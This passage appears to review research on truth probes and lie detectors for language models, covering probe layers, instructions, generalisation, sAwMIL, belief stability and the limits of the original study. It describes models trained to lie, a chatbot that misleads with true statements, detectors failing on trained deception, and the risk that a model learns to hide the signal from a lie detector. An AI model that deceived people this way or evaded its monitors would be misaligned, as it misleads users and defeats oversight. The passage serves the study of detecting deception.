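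From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar statements. But between layers 4 and 10 it showed the early-layer reversal on negated statements, scoring about 0. A probe's accuracy on statements like those in its training data is therefore a poor guide to which layer to use.

The researchers found that the truth direction changed when they added an instruction, the question "Is the following correct?", before each statement. For simple facts, the directions with and without the question were almost perpendicular in the early and middle layers, and probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy at some layers when the question was present.

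The effect wasn't always harmful. A probe trained on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", scored 0.96 on simple facts without instructions. When both the training and test statements came with instructions, it scored 1.0.

A more basic problem is that probes did poorly on statements harder than those they were trained on. For statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund," a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained usable information about the longer lists, but the direction learned from shorter lists did not capture it. In arithmetic, probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

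A model that misreports a company's accounts would make claims more like these than like "Riga is in Latvia". The study didn't test sAwMIL, which might do better because it can use tokens other than the last. Longer lists also make longer sentences, and the researchers acknowledge they can't rule out an effect of length.

### Probes on models that deceive

Testing a lie detector properly requires a model that verifiably believes the opposite of what it outputs. *Did You Lie?* reports that most existing models trained to lie for research don't meet this standard, but that 13 reasoning models trained for the paper do. Their written reasoning gives evidence that they hold the opposite belief, and there is also evidence that they lie in situations not used in training. For comparison, the paper includes a broad set of tests in which a prompt induces the lie.

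The detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt induced the lying. When the lying came from training, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. The authors conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims that a model is lying, though they may be useful alongside other methods.

One possible explanation is that a prompt asking for a lie changes the activations in ways a detector can pick up without measuring the model's beliefs. Another is that training a model to lie changes its activations, so a direction learned elsewhere no longer fits. Adding a third class wouldn't solve either problem. The result is especially worrying because people most want to catch the lies that nobody asked the model to tell.

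In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Suppose a buyer asks a car dealer's chatbot whether a car has ever been in an accident, and the chatbot answers that the car passed an inspection last month. If the car did pass, a perfect truth probe and a perfect three-way probe would both label the answer "true".

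### Later work with sAwMIL

Searches of the preprint literature found no outside group that has used or replicated sAwMIL. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* discusses the method but doesn't run it. The study of moving boundaries and the one other published use both have Eliassi-Rad as a co-author.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) treats sAwMIL's three labels as belief, disbelief and suspended judgement. It measures how well a model's belief P holds up when combined with each other statement x that the model believes or suspends judgement on. The model reads "Given x, P." and a probe scores the result. The stability of P is the share of these statements x for which its score stays above a threshold. Across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the typical stability was 0.88 for beliefs about cities,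 0.74 for words and 0.71 for medicines.

The researchers then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs that the probe had scored as equally probable, the less stable ones shifted more on average in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. This result links the probe's readings to what models later output, a link that accuracy on labelled statements can't show. Part of the link may come from the statements themselves, however, because the same ones tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models. The researchers note that this pattern could reflect properties of the statements or of the shared method.

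### The paper's stated limits

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge several limits of their study. Every statement is in English and relates two things, such as a city and a country, and the only negation is a simple "not". They chose these statements because their truth is clear and doesn't depend on context, but real lies often lack both properties. The invented statements stand in for everything a model doesn't know, and the researchers want them checked against more natural cases, such as facts that emerged after a model's training.

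All 16 models are open and have between about 3 and 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger or proprietary ones. The tests also cover only single turns and don't show how the probe behaves over a conversation or under different instructions, where a deceptive model would normally operate.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad didn't test the probe against adversaries, and they don't guarantee that its directions resist manipulation or concealment. They warn that someone who knows the directions could use them to push a model towards misinformation. There is also a risk that a model trained to avoid being flagged by a lie detector might learn to hide the signal instead of becoming honest.
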